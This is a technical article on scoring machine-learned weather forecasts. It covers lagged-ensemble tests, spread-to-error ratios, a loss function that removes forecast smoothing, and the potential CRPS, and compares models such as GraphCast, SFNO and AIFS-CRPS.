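Brenowitz and colleagues used forecasts started every 12 hours from 2 January to 29 October 2018, a period outside the models' training data. They first built lagged ensembles from ECMWF's high-resolution forecast and compared them with its operational perturbed ensemble. At day 5, the lagged ensemble's global CRPS for 500-hPa height predicted much of the day-to-day variation in the operational ensemble's score. Some of this agreement may be seasonal, since errors change over the year. The lagged ensemble scored better on average, but it had the unfair advantage of including members with lead times as short as three days.

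GraphCast and Pangu-Weather both had smaller single-forecast errors than ECMWF's physics-based model, and GraphCast's advantage grew with lead time. But all three were nearly tied in the ensemble scores, though Pangu-Weather had the lowest CRPS for 500-hPa height at many lead times.

GraphCast also had less spread than the others for a given error in the ensemble mean. Brenowitz and colleagues suspected that its training was the cause. A machine-learned weather model usually predicts six hours ahead, then uses its output as the starting state for the next prediction. Developers can train a model on one such step or on a chain of them, and they trained GraphCast on chains of 12 steps, or three days. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error three days ahead is the average of the possible outcomes, which is smoother than any one of them.

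To test this explanation, they trained versions of another network, SFNO, on chains of 1 to 11 steps. Longer chains greatly reduced the error of single forecasts but improved the CRPS and the ensemble mean much less, and each extension reduced the spread. This experiment is stronger evidence than the comparison between GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, which differ in many other ways. SFNO versions that kept more detail in their internal maps had more spread, though not significantly more skill.

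These models are now outdated, and GraphCast's developers dropped multi-step training in its successor, GenCast, which produces ensembles. The test remained useful for choosing a design. In *Huge Ensembles Part I*, Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2024) used nine-member lagged ensembles to compare SFNO networks with 48 million, 218 million and 1.1 billion parameters, so they didn't have to design and tune a full ensemble for each candidate. They chose the largest network because its ratio of spread to error was closest to 1, and trained it on single steps only. For the final system, they trained 29 copies of the network and perturbed the starting states, which matched spread to error much better than the lagged ensembles did.

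### Changing what the model learns

Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the smoothing at its source in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*. They separated the squared error by the size of weather features. For features of one size, let a be their amplitude in the forecast, b their amplitude in reality, and c a measure of how well the two patterns line up, with 1 for a perfect match. The squared error is

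(a − b)² + 2ab(1 − c).

Reducing the amplitude a makes the second term smaller, so the error is lowest at a = cb, which is too weak whenever the match is imperfect. Subich and colleagues replaced ab in that term with the larger of a² and b², so that weakening the features no longer lowers the error. With b = 1 and c = 0.5, halving a from 1 to 0.5 lowers the old error from 1 to 0.75 but raises the new one from 1 to 1.25.

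They retrained an existing version of GraphCast with this loss, which took about 26 days on one graphics processor. In five-day forecasts, the original model lost a quarter of the real variability at wavelengths of 1,250 km. The retrained model's variability stayed realistic down to about 160 km, below which its longer forecasts had too much. It also predicted tropical cyclones of more realistic strength and located them as accurately as before.

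A model could produce realistic variability by adding meaningless noise, so Subich and colleagues ran the nine-member lagged test on forecasts for 2022. The table gives the CRPS at day 5; lower scores are better. Geopotential is height multiplied by gravity.

| Version of GraphCast | Geopotential, 500 hPa (m²/s²) | Temperature, 850 hPa (K) | Humidity, 700 hPa (g/kg) | West–east wind, 850 hPa (m/s) |
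|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.3 | 0.691 | 0.523 | 1.340 |
| Retrained, squared error | 82.1 | 0.664 | 0.526 | 1.335 |
| Retrained, absolute error | 80.6 | 0.654 | 0.499 | 1.313 |
| Retrained, new loss, one step | 94.7 | 0.721 | 0.558 | 1.485 |
| Retrained, new loss, 12 steps | 80.5 | 0.653 | 0.510 | 1.341 |

The new loss with 12 steps improved the geopotential score by 4.6 per cent, but extra training with the old loss alone gave more than half of that gain. Training on absolute error did about as well for geopotential and temperature and better for humidity and wind. Those forecasts were still too smooth at small scales, so a good score in this test does not prove that a forecast has realistic detail. Training on absolute error may score well because the first part of the CRPS is itself an average absolute error.

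The one-step version had more spread than the original but a worse CRPS for all four variables, because its forecasts were less accurate. At long lead times, its ratio of spread to error was close to the 12-step version's for most variables. Multi-step training thus seems to reduce spread mainly when combined with squared error.

### Why spread need not equal error

The usual rule says that, for an ensemble of m members,

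√[(m + 1)/m] × spread / error of the mean = 1.

The rule treats the observed value as one more interchangeable member. Lagged members differ in error variance, so the rule may not hold for them.

In an idealised example, the variance of the unpredictable part of the weather grows in proportion to lead time, and a perfect model adds independent random variation of the same size to each run. For any two runs, half the expected squared difference equals the unpredictable variance at the older run's lead time, and the covariance of their errors equals that variance at the newer run's lead time. Older runs therefore increase the spread, while newer ones limit the error of the mean. For nine runs with lead times of three to seven days, the ratio of spread to error is 1.16. If the lead times were centred on day 8 instead of day 5, the ratio would be 1.10, because the same differences in age would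 be smaller relative to the lead times.

In this example, a lagged ensemble with a ratio of 1 at day 5 would thus have too little spread. If the runs contained only the predictable part, the ratio would be 0.47. The test can easily detect such severe smoothing, but it cannot show that a model with a ratio of 1 is better than one with 1.1. Brenowitz and colleagues therefore compared the machine-learned models with lagged runs of ECMWF's model instead of treating 1 as the target.

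Equal weights may also favour smooth models. Subich and colleagues suggest that early smoothing made equal weights more suitable for the original GraphCast than for their sharper version. This could explain why their new loss improved the CRPS more clearly than the error of the ensemble mean.

Even interchangeable members can satisfy the rule without being reliable. Dirkson and Buehner show in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* that reliability also requires each member to have the right mean and variance over many forecasts. Suppose the members of a large ensemble each have only 80 per cent of the real standard deviation, and correlate at 0.6 with the truth and 0.47 with one another. The squared spread and the squared error of the ensemble mean are then both 0.34 times the real variance, so their ratio is 1 even though every member varies too little.

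### A rival test

Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*, praise the lagged test but propose a different way to turn single forecasts into probabilities. For each model, they pair every forecast at one lead time with its outcome and fit the probability distributions that give the lowest CRPS, requiring only that a higher forecast never lead to a lower distribution. They call the resulting score the potential CRPS.

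This method does not require choosing an interval or a number of runs, and it does not mix lead times. Shrinking all of a model's forecasts towards their average leaves the score unchanged. The score is slightly too favourable because the fit uses the same outcomes as the test. Still, for ECMWF's high-resolution forecast, it came very close to the CRPS of the operational ensemble. GraphCast scored better than the ECMWF forecast. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) extends the measure to give more weight to extremes.

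The two tests can rank models in opposite orders. In the earlier wind example, the lagged test favored the sharp model, but the potential CRPS favors the smooth one (1.13 m/s against 1.38 m/s) because random variation makes a single forecast less informative. This may be why GraphCast clearly beat ECMWF's forecast under one test and nearly tied with it under the other. The potential CRPS is the better test for calibrating a single forecast, while the lagged test is more relevant to building an ensemble from the model.

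### Models that generate their own ensembles

Many newer models produce ensembles directly, and researchers can score those without lagged runs. Developers often train these models on the CRPS. During training, the network makes at least two forecasts from the same state with different random numbers. Identical forecasts earn no credit for spread, so the network learns to vary them by a realistic amount. ECMWF took this approach in *AIFS-CRPS* (2024). The model did not smooth its forecasts, and it beat the centre's physics-based ensemble for most variables.

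Such ensembles now take little computing power. *Sonny-ENS* (Cheon, 2026) describes one that trained in 2.7 days on a single graphics processor and makes a 15-day forecast with 51 members in 69 seconds. On forecasts for 2022, it had a lower CRPS than ECMWF's ensemble for 96 per cent of 570 combinations of variable and lead time, and its ratio of spread to error averaged 0.99. These forecasts started from ERA5, which gives the ensemble an advantage at short range. When it started from ECMWF's operational analysis instead, its CRPS rose by 9 to 14 per cent on the first day, but by less than 1.5 per cent after day 10.

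Single-forecast scores can be misleading for machine-learned weather models. *FourCastNet 3* (2025) notes that its individual members lose skill at long lead times because they are sharper than older machine-learned forecasts. *HealDA* (2026) tested machine-learned analyses and found that single members started from them were about as accurate as those started from ERA5. The ensemble scores showed a larger gap, typically equivalent to less than a day of lead time.

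Brenowitz and colleagues recommended ordinary ensemble scores for the final evaluation of such systems. A lagged test could give single-forecast models an unfair advantage over models that already solve the harder problem of generating an ensemble. The lagged test is still useful where only single forecasts exist. According to *Beyond the record* (2026), public archives of machine-learned ensembles are still less common than archives of single forecasts. Developers also still release single-forecast models, such as the 1-km Swiss model in *Varda-single-1.0* (2026). Its evaluation started a forecast only every 30 hours, which is too infrequent for nine members 12 hours apart. Storing more frequent runs would let others run the test.

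Neither a lagged test nor a direct ensemble score based on the CRPS checks whether the forecasts for different places are consistent with each other. Howard and Barnes (2026), in *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?*, trained a model to predict sea level at eight stations on the US East Coast. The model had a better CRPS than climatology at every station, but it represented how the stations vary together less well than random draws from past years did. In a simpler simulated atmosphere, the gap between skill at individual locations and skill at representing how they vary together was largest for ensembles made by perturbing the starting states of a single-forecast network. A port authority that needs the chance of flooding at two harbours on the same day would have to test forecasts of that joint event directly.
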